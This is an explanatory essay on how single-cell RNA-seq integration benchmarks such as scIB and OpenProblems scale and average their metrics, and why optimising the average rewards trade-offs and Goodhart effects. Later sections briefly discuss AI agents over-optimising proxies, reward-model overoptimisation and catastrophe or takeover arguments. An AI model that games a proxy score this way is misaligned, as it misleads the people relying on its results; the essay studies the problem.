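# Optimising a method against an averaged multi-metric benchmark

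## How single-cell integration methods are scored

A benchmark is a fixed collection of datasets and scoring formulas on which researchers compare methods that do the same job. Each formula, called a metric, turns a method's output on a dataset into one number. Because most jobs have several aspects, many benchmarks use a dozen metrics or more. Their organisers then combine the values into an aggregate score, usually a plain or weighted mean, and rank the methods by it. Users pick tools from the ranking, and developers can adjust a method until its average rises without necessarily making the method better. Single-cell biology has well-documented cases of this, and the averages there help determine which software is used to process data from real tissue.

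### Why integration has two aims

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and the technique counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. This produces a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Older "bulk" methods give only the average over a piece of tissue, so they cannot separate the gene activity of tumour cells from that of the immune cells among them. With single-cell data, biologists can sort cells into types, such as T cells or fibroblasts, and label each cell accordingly.

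A single study usually covers few donors, so researchers pool data from several studies. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 prostate studies into an atlas of 754,195 cells from 106 donors. Pooling introduces batch effects, which are differences between groups of cells that come from how the cells were handled or measured rather than from their biology. Differences in sequencing depth, laboratory protocol, reagents and sampling time can cause them. For example, two T cells of the same kind processed in different laboratories may look less alike in the raw data than they really are.

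Integration means combining single-cell datasets so that batch effects are removed and biological differences are kept. Some methods return a corrected gene table, and some return a graph that links each cell to its nearest neighbours. Many return an embedding, a list of coordinates for each cell, chosen so that similar cells lie close together. Analysts then use the integrated data to cluster the cells, draw maps of them and look for rare types, so anything the method removed is missing from those analyses too.

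Nothing in the raw data shows which part of a difference between batches is technical. Experiments also sample different mixtures of cell types, so the shift between two batches contains both an artefact and some real biology, as McCarter (2026) explains in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*. A method that forces the batches to look identical removes both. As an extreme case, OpenProblems, a public benchmark for single-cell methods, includes a control that assigns coordinates to cells at random. On the leaderboard in Open Problems' *Batch Integration*, this control ranks near the top on one metric of batch mixing and last on five of the eight metrics of biology. Leaving the data unchanged keeps both the biology and the batch effects.

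Real methods fall between these extremes. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, describe a lung dataset with samples from the airways and the parenchyma, where gas exchange happens. Endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels, do different work in the two places. Two popular methods, Seurat v3 and BBKNN, merged the two groups of endothelial cells, while a third, Scanorama, kept them separate. The merger matters little to an analyst who wants a broad overview of cell types, but it hides a difference that an analyst studying gas exchange needs to see.

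The same study shows the conflict between removing batch effects and conserving biology. Luecken and colleagues also tested the methods on data about chromatin accessibility, which is which stretches of DNA are open for use in a cell. When they analysed the data by open stretch, the integrated data scored 0.61 on average for conserving biology and 0.50 for removing batch effects. When they summarised the stretches gene by gene, the averages were 0.39 and 0.66. The summary had already discarded much of the difference between cell types, so the batches mixed more easily. Giving every gene the same mean and variance, a common preprocessing step for RNA data, also improved batch removal in 79% of comparisons and worsened the conservation of biology in 72%.

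### The fourteen metrics of scIB

Luecken and colleagues argue that without agreed metrics, people would judge integration methods by their own impressions of plots. To avoid this, they built scIB (single-cell integration benchmarking), which compares 16 methods on 13 tasks: five with RNA data, six with chromatin data and two with simulated cells. The smallest RNA task has 16,382 pancreas cells in nine batches, and the largest has 978,734 mouse brain cells. Because preprocessing matters so much, they tried up to 68 combinations of method and preprocessing on each task, for a total of 590 attempted runs. To get a ground truth for the real data, they labelled the cell types in each batch separately before integration, using the names in published annotations, the overlap between sets of marker genes derived from the data, and manual clustering.

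Each run is scored on fourteen metrics. Five measure batch correction, or how well cells from different batches are mixed, and nine measure bio-conservation, or how well biological structure is kept.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and normalised mutual information (NMI) measure how well clusters of the integrated data match the cell-type labels. The benchmark software clusters the data at 20 resolutions, from coarse to fine, and scores the clustering with the highest NMI. ARI counts the pairs of cells that are grouped together in both the clusters and the labels, or separated in both, and corrects for chance. NMI measures how much information a cell's cluster gives about its label. Both scores are 1 when the clusters match the labels perfectly and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

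Silhouette width compares a cell's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. scIB uses the average silhouette width (ASW) in two ways. It groups cells by type and gives a higher score when the types are clearly separated. It also groups the cells within each type by batch and gives a lower score when the batches are separated, a use that has since drawn criticism.

Another family of metrics uses each cell's nearest neighbours. kBET, the *k*-nearest-neighbour batch effect test, samples cells of one type and tests whether the mix of batches around each matches the overall mix; the score is 1 minus the share of neighbourhoods that fail. The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) is roughly the number of neighbours one can draw before a batch comes up twice. This batch version is called iLISI, with "i" for integration. With B batches, it runs from 1 (all neighbours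 from one batch) to B (perfect mixing), and scIB converts the median value x to (x − 1)/(B − 1). cLISI applies the same calculation to cell types but reverses the scale, because neighbours should be of the same type.

Graph connectivity takes the nearest-neighbour graph, keeps only the cells of one type, and finds the largest connected piece. The score is the fraction of that type's cells in the piece, averaged over all types, so a cell type that has split into separate pieces, for example one per batch, scores low. scIB counts this as batch correction. Principal-component regression, the last of the batch-correction metrics, estimates how much of the total variance in the data is explained by batch. It regresses each principal component (an axis of greatest variation) on batch, multiplies the resulting R² by the variance along that axis, and adds up the products. A good method lowers this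 total from its value before integration.

Two metrics score how well a method preserves isolated labels, the cell types that occur in the fewest batches and that a method is therefore most likely to merge with other types. The isolated-label F1 score measures how close the best single cluster comes to containing all of the type's cells and no others. The isolated-label silhouette measures how far the type is separated from the rest.

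Three more metrics measure how well a method preserves biological variation that the labels don't capture. Dividing cells switch on a known set of genes, and cell-cycle conservation compares the variance these genes explain in each batch before and after integration. The score is 1 − |after − before| / before, so a method loses points for either exaggerating or erasing the signal. Trajectory conservation measures how well a method preserves the order of cells along a gradual developmental path, such as the one from blood stem cells to red blood cells. The score is (s + 1)/2, where s is the rank correlation between the order before integration and the order after, so an order unrelated to the original still gets 0.5. Highly variable gene (HVG) conservation compares lists of up to 500 of the most variable genes in each batch before and after integration. It applies only to methods that return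 a corrected gene table.

Most of these metrics depend on the cell-type labels. ARI, NMI, cLISI, cell-type silhouette and both isolated-label metrics compare the output with them directly. Batch silhouette, kBET and graph connectivity also use them, because each works within one cell type at a time. Only iLISI, principal-component regression, cell-cycle conservation and HVG conservation use no cell-type labels. scIB classes trajectory conservation as label-free too, but its starting point comes from a cell-type cluster that the annotators picked.

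The level of detail in the labels depends on who wrote them. In the lung data, the labels distinguished states of neutrophils (a kind of white blood cell) but not the location of endothelial cells. Two of the 16 methods, scGen and scANVI, take the labels as an input. Luecken and colleagues found that only these two preserved neutrophil states that occur in a single batch, while scGen in particular removes unlabelled variation that coincides with batch. They advise judging these two methods separately, which an overall ranking does not do.

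### From fourteen numbers to one

Nearly all the metrics can range from 0 to 1, but in practice their raw values fall in different parts of that range. *VampPrior Unleashed* (Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) tabulates scores for several models on six atlases, where cLISI is 0.999 or 1.000 for every model and iLISI never exceeds 0.332. In a plain average, cLISI would add almost the same amount to every model's score. Benchmarks therefore scale raw values to a common range with fixed end points before averaging them. scIB and OpenProblems choose the end points differently.

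scIB takes them from the competitors. For each metric on each task, the worst run becomes 0, the best becomes 1, and a run with raw value Y gets

(Y − min) / (max − min).

The software averages the scaled values within each group of metrics and combines the two means:

overall score = 0.6 × bio-conservation + 0.4 × batch correction.

If a metric does not apply to a method's output, it is left out of the mean for its group. When all fourteen metrics apply, each batch-correction metric accounts for 8% of the overall score and each bio-conservation metric for a little under 7%. The nine metrics that use labels directly account for 64% in total. For a method that returns only a graph, as few as three metrics remain in each group, which raises the weight of each batch-correction metric to 13% and each bio-conservation metric to 20%. To rank methods across tasks, Luecken and colleagues used each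 method's best preprocessing, ranked the methods on every task with real data, and averaged the ranks. A method that crashed on a task received the rank of the unintegrated data.

OpenProblems has a batch-integration task that builds on scIB but uses its own datasets and its own rule for scaling scores. Version 2.0.0 has six atlases and 13 metrics, which are scIB's fourteen without trajectory conservation. For each metric and dataset, the best value reached by any of seven control methods becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0. Two of the controls are designed to cheat by placing each cell according to its cell-type label alone, and one of these adds a little random noise. Three shuffle coordinates at random, one among all cells, one within batches and one within cell types. The other two do no integration.

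A real method can score outside that range, so the scoring code in Open Problems' *Batch integration* clamps the scaled values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. It counts a missing value as 0, then takes the unweighted mean of all 78 values (13 metrics on six datasets). Eight of the 13 metrics are about biology, so biology gets 62% of the weight, close to the 60% it gets in scIB.

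Clamping scaled scores to between 0 and 1 can hide extreme values. The quality checks on the same page flag a scaled iLISI of 35 for BBKNN, on a scale where the best control defines 1. Raw iLISI cannot exceed 1, so the best and worst controls must have been within 0.03 of each other on that dataset, and almost any mixing would have given a scaled score above 1. Clamping reduces the 35 to 1 and raises Scanorama's −1.53 for variable genes to 0.

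The treatment of missing values matters even more, because they count as zero. BBKNN lacks 43 of its 78 values, so perfect results on the other 35 would give it a score of only 0.45. Some of those values are missing through no failure of BBKNN, which returns a graph, because OpenProblems does not run kBET on graphs, to save computing time. Even the controls that copy the labels lack nine values each and cannot score above 0.88.

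The table below applies both rules to invented scores for three methods on one dataset, with two metrics from each group. kBET failed to run for method C.

| | ARI (bio) | Cell cycle (bio) | iLISI (batch) | kBET (batch) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: method A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | |
| Raw: method B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| Raw: method C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | missing | |
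| Raw: worst control | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | |
| Raw: best control | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | |
| scIB rule: A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.60** |
| scIB rule: B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| scIB rule: C | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | left out | 0.35 |
| OpenProblems rule: A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| OpenProblems rule: B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 | **0.71** |
| OpenProblems rule: C | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

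Method A ranks first under scIB's rule and B ranks first under the OpenProblems rule, from identical outputs, because the two rules scale scores differently. For example, scIB converts A's iLISI of 0.20 to 0 because it is the lowest of the three, while OpenProblems converts it to 0.80 because it is four fifths of the way to the best control. B and C both beat the best control on iLISI, with scaled values of 1.6 and 1.2, but clamping removes the difference between them. C ranks last under the OpenProblems rule only because its kBET value is missing. The average of its other three metrics would be 0.74, the highest in the table. Under scIB's rule, a method's score also depends on which other methods are compared. If C were removed, B would fall from 0.55 to 0.40 with no change in its output, because it would then be the worst on both biology metrics.

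### Why benchmarks average, and who uses the result

Luecken and colleagues used many metrics to avoid favouring a method that optimises only one. BBKNN, for example, builds its graph by looking for neighbours in every batch, which is close to what iLISI measures, so a benchmark with iLISI alone would favour it by construction. They write that no method ranked highly across the fourteen metrics by optimising only one. They scaled the metrics so that each had the same weight within its group and the same power to separate methods. They took the mean before ranking, which follows advice from machine-learning competitions and allows comparison between methods with different numbers of applicable metrics. Scaling with standard scores instead of the minimum and maximum gave nearly the same rankings (a rank correlation above 0.96 on every task).

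These reasons are fair but limited in scope. The check with standard scores changes the scaling but keeps the same metrics and 60/40 weights. The point about BBKNN concerns methods that happen to resemble one metric, and doesn't address a developer who tunes a method against the mean of all fourteen.

Luecken, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and benchmarking open problems in single-cell analysis*, present OpenProblems as a guide for users and a "quantifiable target" for method developers, including machine-learning researchers who know no biology. As evidence that this works, their competitions on two of the tasks drew more than 260 participants in 2021 and 1,600 in 2022, and several top entries came from people who had never handled single-cell data. However, competitors who don't know the biology have little except the score to guide them. A target for developers needs to be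 a single number, and the controls are there to make every metric contribute equally to it. *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying*, a 2025 benchmark, scales its metrics in a similar way, with randomly chosen genes among its baselines.

Papers from 2026 still lead with the aggregate score. Stirn and colleagues changed one component of scVI, a widely used neural network for integration, and describe as most notable that scIB's total score rose on all six OpenProblems atlases. The gains ranged from 0.002 on Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of many human organs, to 0.067 on mouse pancreas, and the batch-correction part of the score fell on three of the six. McCarter's method, ConDo, has the highest overall score on four of the six atlases. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026)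 reports that the system produced 40 methods with a higher OpenProblems mean than any method on the public leaderboard.

Cho and colleagues built their prostate atlas with scANVI because it had the highest aggregate score of the six options they compared, at 0.74 against 0.69 for Harmony. They attribute its score to label-guided integration. But scANVI received cell-type labels during training, and all five bio-conservation metrics in the comparison measure agreement with cell-type labels.

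These papers compute different quantities, so their scores cannot be compared with one another. Stirn and colleagues take the 60/40 mean of raw values without scaling, as the arithmetic in their table confirms. Cho and colleagues scale between the best and worst of their six options. McCarter scales across methods and controls together and drops metrics that are not available throughout, which leaves seven for the comparison of all methods. Aygün and colleagues follow the OpenProblems rule.

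The scoring rule also changes between versions. A release candidate for the next version of Open Problems' *Batch Integration*, 2.1.0, has 17 metrics and still ranks methods by the scaled overall mean. All four new metrics reward mixing batches. In a plain mean over the full set, adding them raises batch correction's share of the score from 5/13 to 9/17, a majority, even though no explicit weights changed.

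## Why maximising an average rewards trade-offs between metrics

An aggregate score that is a weighted mean has the form

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ,

where mᵢ is a method's value on metric i and wᵢ is that metric's weight. When a developer changes the method, S changes by the weighted sum of the changes in the metrics. It rises whenever the weighted gains are larger than the weighted losses, no matter which metrics gain and which lose.

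### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a method scores 0.70 on bio-conservation and 0.50 on batch correction. With scIB's weights, its overall score is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.620. The developer then strengthens the batch removal, which lowers bio-conservation to 0.62 and raises batch correction to 0.65. The drop in bio-conservation takes 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 off the overall score, and the rise in batch correction adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060. The overall score rises by 0.012 to 0.632, so a developer who goes by the score keeps the change even though the output preserves less biology.

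The weights therefore set an exchange rate between metrics, meaning how much of one a method can lose for a given gain in another without lowering the aggregate score. A gain of x in metric j offsets a loss of up to (wⱼ/wᵢ)x in metric i. With weights of 0.4 for batch correction and 0.6 for bio-conservation, the ratio is two thirds, so the gain of 0.15 in batch correction would have offset a loss of 0.10 in bio-conservation. In a weighted mean, this rate is the same at every level of the metrics. A loss of 0.08 in bio-conservation lowers the aggregate score by the same amount whether the value falls from 0.90 to 0.82 or from 0.10 to nearly zero (0.02).

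People who choose weights usually think about which metrics matter more, and may never work out the exchange rates those weights imply. The best-documented example is the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations combines life expectancy, education and income into one number for each country. The trade-off between components in any composite index is the ratio of their marginal weights (NYU DRI, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, 2010). Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy. It was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe, so the index would have counted a policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by $0.52 and shortened lives by a year as progress. The reports that accompany the index had never discussed these rates.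 They differ between countries because the index has used a geometric mean since 2010, and Ravallion (2012) remarks that most users would not notice the change in the implicit weight on longevity.

If a method trails the leader by d on a plain mean of n values, it needs a total gain of n × d. Its developer can reach that total by changing the fewest values if they start with those that have the most room to rise. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* for language-model benchmarks, where each value is the score on a different test set and developers raise it by training on the test questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the median model of the 22 they examined could reach first place by training on 16 subjects. They assume that training brings the score on a subject to 1 and never lowers any other score, so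 a real developer would probably need more. On OpenProblems, which has 78 values, a method that is 0.02 behind needs a total gain of 1.56, and raising two values from 0.2 to 1 would give it 1.6.

Averaging over cells hides another trade-off. In one embedding, half of the cells might have neighbours of the right type but only from their own batch, while the other half mix well across batches but sit among the wrong types. It would score 0.5 for biology and 0.5 for mixing. A second embedding that is right in both respects for half of the cells and wrong in both for the rest would get the same scores, but only the second gives the analyst any usable cells. *Benchmarking and Optimizing Organism Wide Single-Cell RNA Alignment Methods* (Díaz-Mejía, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of scIB and uses its own score, which counts a cell only if it passes on both biology and mixing.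 In its comparison of methods on collections of 11 and 46 human studies, accuracy at predicting cell types was only weakly related to success on kBET, and in many cases a method was good at only one of the two.

### How scaling and overlap change the rates

The exchange rates above apply to scaled values. The rates between raw metrics use each weight divided by the distance between that metric's scaling end points, because scaling turns a raw gain of x into x/(max − min).

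Suppose all methods score between 0.90 and 0.92 on graph connectivity and between 0.2 and 0.8 on kBET, and the two metrics have equal weights, as in scIB. A raw gain of 0.01 is half of the range on graph connectivity, so it becomes 0.5 after scaling. On kBET, the same gain is one sixtieth of the range and becomes 0.017. The gain therefore raises the average 30 times as much on graph connectivity as on kBET. A developer could give up 0.29 on kBET to gain 0.01 on graph connectivity and still raise the average, even if 0.01 is no more than the difference between two random seeds.

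scIB takes its end points from the methods in the comparison, so these rates shift when the field of competitors changes. If someone adds a method that scores 0.50 on graph connectivity, the range there widens from 0.02 to 0.42. A gain of 0.01 then buys only 0.014 on kBET, where before it bought 0.30. Nobody has touched the weights. The fixed controls of OpenProblems prevent this particular shift, but the rate still depends on how far apart the controls happen to be, and clamping makes some losses free by removing everything below the lower end point. The problem is common to weighted sums. *Add or Multiply?*, a tutorial on ranking by several criteria, describes how the seemingly harmless choice of normalisation leads to markedly different rankings.

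Overlap between metrics also changes the trade-off rates. If two metrics measure nearly the same quality, improving that quality raises both scores and counts under both weights. When all fourteen scIB metrics apply, the six bio-conservation metrics that compare the output directly with the labels make up 40% of the overall score, while cell-cycle conservation makes up a little under 7%. A method could fall from 1 to 0 on cell-cycle conservation and keep the same overall score if the six label metrics rose by 0.17 on average. These six metrics are not exact duplicates, since ARI and the isolated-label scores can diverge, but a developer who finds a way to fit the labels more closely can expect several of them to rise.

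When metrics overlap, the quality they share also has more influence on the ranking than its weights suggest. Suppose three metrics have equal weights and equal spread across methods, and two of them always move together while the third is unrelated to them. The aggregate is then (2a + b)/3, where a is the value of the duplicated metric and b is the value of the unrelated one. The duplicated quality has two thirds of the weight but accounts for four fifths of the variance of the aggregate, because variance grows with the square of the weight.

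Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured this discrepancy in five published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They compared each component's stated weight with its main effect, the share of the variation in the index that the component accounts for by itself. The two hardly ever matched. In many cases, because of the correlations between components, no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance. An organiser who notices that labels dominate a benchmark may therefore be unable to correct this by reweighting, and would have to drop or replace metrics.

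### Two kinds of overfitting

A score can rise without the method getting better because of overfitting to the test data, which is the usual suspicion, or because of trade-offs between metrics. The two problems need different names because different checks detect them. Data overfitting produces a high score that would fall on fresh data under the same metrics, whereas a score raised by metric overfitting would hold on fresh data but not reflect the quality the metrics stand for.

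Let S(test) be a method's score on the benchmark's datasets, S(all) the average score it would get over all datasets of the same sort, and Q its real quality, expressed on the same scale. Then

S(test) − Q = [S(test) − S(all)] + [S(all) − Q].

The difference between S(test) and S(all) is data overfitting, and the difference between S(all) and Q is metric overfitting. Fresh datasets give a new estimate of S(all), so they reveal when a score depends on accidents of the original data. They don't measure the difference between S(all) and Q, because the same formulas produce the score each time.

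In the scIB lung data, for example, the labels ignore the location of endothelial cells. A method could therefore merge the two groups without lowering its scores on the metrics that use labels, and it would score higher on mixing if the groups came from different batches. Merging them would raise its score again on a new lung dataset with equally broad labels. The method would then pass the test for data overfitting, even though the analyst studying gas exchange would again lose the difference between the groups. Only a dataset with finer labels would reveal the problem, and because finer labels change what the metrics measure, using one amounts to testing with a new metric.

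A method can suffer from both problems at once. Researchers have studied the repeated use of test data much more closely, and most of the evidence, discussed later, comes from machine learning.

### Goodhart's law applied to an average

Metric overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that these regularities are real, not spurious, but depend on the institutions of the period in which the data were gathered. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about a different pressure, the auditing of British universities, in *'Improving ratings'*. Her wording, which *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) traces to 1997, is now the familiar one: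 "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's version suits benchmarks better because it explains why a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. All 16 methods in scIB predate the benchmark, so any link they show between a high average and a useful result arose before developers could optimise for that average.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimisation can break the link between a goal and a metric. They consider a single metric for simplicity and expect several metrics to behave similarly. All four types apply to an aggregate score because it is a single number.

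Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest values of the metric also chooses large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. On a leaderboard, the method with the highest average is likely to be good but also lucky in its datasets, random seed or the particular weaknesses of the metrics.

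In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to a region where the usual relationship between a metric and its goal no longer holds. Among ordinary integration methods, better mixing usually means fewer batch effects remain. At the extreme, good mixing means no biology is left, as with the control that scatters cells at random. An average gives some protection because it includes the biology metrics. That protection weakens when a search finds outputs that score well on most of the metrics but are unlike those of any earlier method, because nobody has checked what a high average means for such outputs. *Embedded Agency* describes this type as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes abruptly.

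Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric, or something connected with it, without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with language model answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length alone makes answers longer but no better. In integration, clusters tend to match the labels when a method has recovered the gene activity that annotators used to tell cell types apart. A developer who gives the method the labels improves the match directly. ARI, NMI and the other label metrics then rise together, although the method may have recovered no more of that gene activity.

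Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. In a benchmark, the organisers want useful methods, but a competitor may mainly want first place and can look for ways to exploit the organisers' assumptions. For example, a developer whose embedding does badly on certain scIB metrics could return only a nearest-neighbour graph, to which those metrics do not apply. A developer could also do this without bad faith, by trying both formats and keeping the one with the higher score.

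### What happens to qualities that no metric measures

The average omits some things that users value, which gives them a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about such omissions in a simple model. The state of the world has L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, and a person's utility rises strictly with each of them. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so a continuous constraint, strictly increasing in every attribute, limits how high they can go together. An optimiser maximises a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in only some of the attributes.

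Their first theorem states that if the optimisation converges to a point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy value, so the point could not have been the optimum.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement into the proxy because these are easier to measure. If the lowest possible value of each attribute is 0, one possible course of the optimisation looks like this:

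| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below where it began. Early success in tuning is therefore weak evidence that more tuning will help. But whether utility ends lower than it began also depends on the starting values. A system that began at 0 on all four attributes would finish at 14.1, a large improvement, even with diversity and well-being still at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the first theorem does not show that the end point is bad.

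A second theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the state far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable, as happens when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit or requires a larger sacrifice. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level.

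Under the same limit on the sum of squares, the weighted average is highest when each quality's value is proportional to its weight, so a quality with too little weight ends up low. If three metrics have equal weights and a fourth has a tenth of that weight, the fourth ends at a tenth of the level of the others. A quality left out of the average has zero weight and ends at zero. Cell-cycle conservation, with 7% of the weight against 40% for agreement with labels, falls between omission and equal weighting.

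How well the model fits integration depends mainly on how far the qualities compete for a shared resource. An embedding has a limited number of coordinates, and a method cannot completely mix two batches while preserving a biological difference that coincides with them. Where such limits apply, the natural thing to sacrifice is variation within a cell type that neither the labels nor another metric captures. Other improvements can be made without a trade-off. A better model of measurement noise can sharpen cell types, mix batches and keep unlabelled states at the same time. While such improvements remain available, the omitted qualities may well rise with the score. Most developers stop long before the end of the optimisation, which is the stage the theorem describes.

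Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss is avoided, and every gain in the proxy is a real gain, if the optimiser has to keep the omitted attributes at their starting values and the proxy is the true utility with those values held fixed. They show that regularly revising the proxy to include whatever currently matters most also helps, provided that the state changes slowly between revisions and the optimiser wastes no resources. Benchmark maintainers can make such revisions by adding metrics for whatever recent methods have started to sacrifice. Holding unmeasured qualities constant is harder, because somebody has to know what they are.

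### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Trying many versions of a method and keeping the best-scoring one is enough to inflate its score, even if the developer doesn't exploit anything. Suppose ten versions all have a true score of 0.600, and each measured score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will score 0.615 on average. With 100 versions the expected best is 0.625, and with 1,000 it is 0.632. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. The option that looks best usually falls short of its estimate, even when each individual estimate is unbiased.

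Versions normally differ in real quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the proportions for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, a fraction ρ² of the expected gain from selection is real and 1 − ρ² is noise. The total gain from selecting among N candidates grows roughly with √(2 ln N), and going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this factor by only 41%. The fractions don't depend on N, so under these assumptions a longer search still finds better methods, but the overstatement of their quality also keeps growing.

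The "noise" in this formula has two sources, which correspond to the two kinds of overfitting. Chance features of the test data cause an error that changes with new data. A metric can also favour a method for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the shape of its clusters, and this error recurs on every dataset. Suppose that real quality, data error and metric error each vary independently among 100 candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The winner's score will be about 0.043 above the average candidate's. On fresh data the lead shrinks to about 0.029, but half of that is still metric error, which the developer could reasonably mistake for real quality.

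A standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the average in proportion to its noise. *Embedded Agency* therefore calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat ("just use Bayes!"), while Manheim and Garrabrant call the same effect unavoidable. Both are right, because shrinking gives a better estimate of the winner's quality but does not remove the error from the choice. When all candidates' scores are equally noisy, shrinking does not change their ranking.

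All this assumes that errors are roughly normal, so that huge ones almost never occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when excessive optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as the tail of the gap becomes heavier relative to that of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers first falls towards zero and then turns negative, so that choosing a higher score gives a worse result.

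Benchmark scores between 0 and 1 have no infinite tails, so these limit theorems do not carry over directly. But a rare candidate with a very large error has much the same effect. Suppose one candidate in a hundred exploits a flaw in the metrics and outscores every candidate that doesn't, but is useless in practice. A developer who keeps the best of ten candidates will pick a useless one about 10% of the time. With 500 candidates, this happens more than 99% of the time. On average, the longer search yields a higher score but a worse candidate. Whether averaged benchmarks in biology contain flaws this large is an empirical question.

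### When an average is a sound target

The strongest advantage of averaging is that it reduces noise. If k metrics measure the same quality with independent errors of equal size, the error of their mean is smaller by a factor of √k. With fourteen metrics and errors of 0.05, the mean has an error of 0.013. A developer who relied on a single metric would tune the method to noise much more. The benefit is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they will be when several metrics use the same labels or the same nearest-neighbour graph. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of the fourteen has an error of 0.037, and adding more metrics of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.035.

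A mean also preserves the size of the differences between methods, and it need not depend on which methods are compared. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM, a suite of tests for language models, at first ranked models by their average win rate against the others. Its 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores instead, partly so that a model's result would not depend on which other models were included.

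Trade-offs are harmless when the metrics cover everything that matters and the weights match the user's priorities. The change that raised S from 0.620 to 0.632 was then an improvement, because this user would give up 0.08 of bio-conservation for 0.15 of batch correction. For single-cell data, one set of weights seems unlikely to suit every user. For example, an analyst who wants a broad overview of cell types and one who studies gas exchange value the same endothelial cells differently.

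Some gains, however, involve no trade-off between metrics. If a change raises some metrics and lowers none, the average rises under any set of positive weights. Users with different priorities can then agree that the method has improved on the qualities measured, though unmeasured ones may have got worse. Readers can easily check whether any metric fell if a paper reports each one before and after the change.

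The remaining condition is how hard anyone optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI agent that maximises a proxy for the true reward. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on existing performance, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law. This agrees with the table above, where moderate optimisation was beneficial. For a benchmark, it suggests that an average that worked well for comparing 16 existing methods may be a poor guide for an automated search through thousands of variants.

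*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures it will face, because a positive correlation with the target in some reference population does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It also notes that not every proxy becomes harmful under such pressure. For an averaged benchmark, validation means comparing the scores with independent evidence of quality among methods that developers have tuned to raise the average. A good correlation among untuned methods does not show whether the correlation will hold after tuning.

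## Islander, a network built to win the single-cell benchmark

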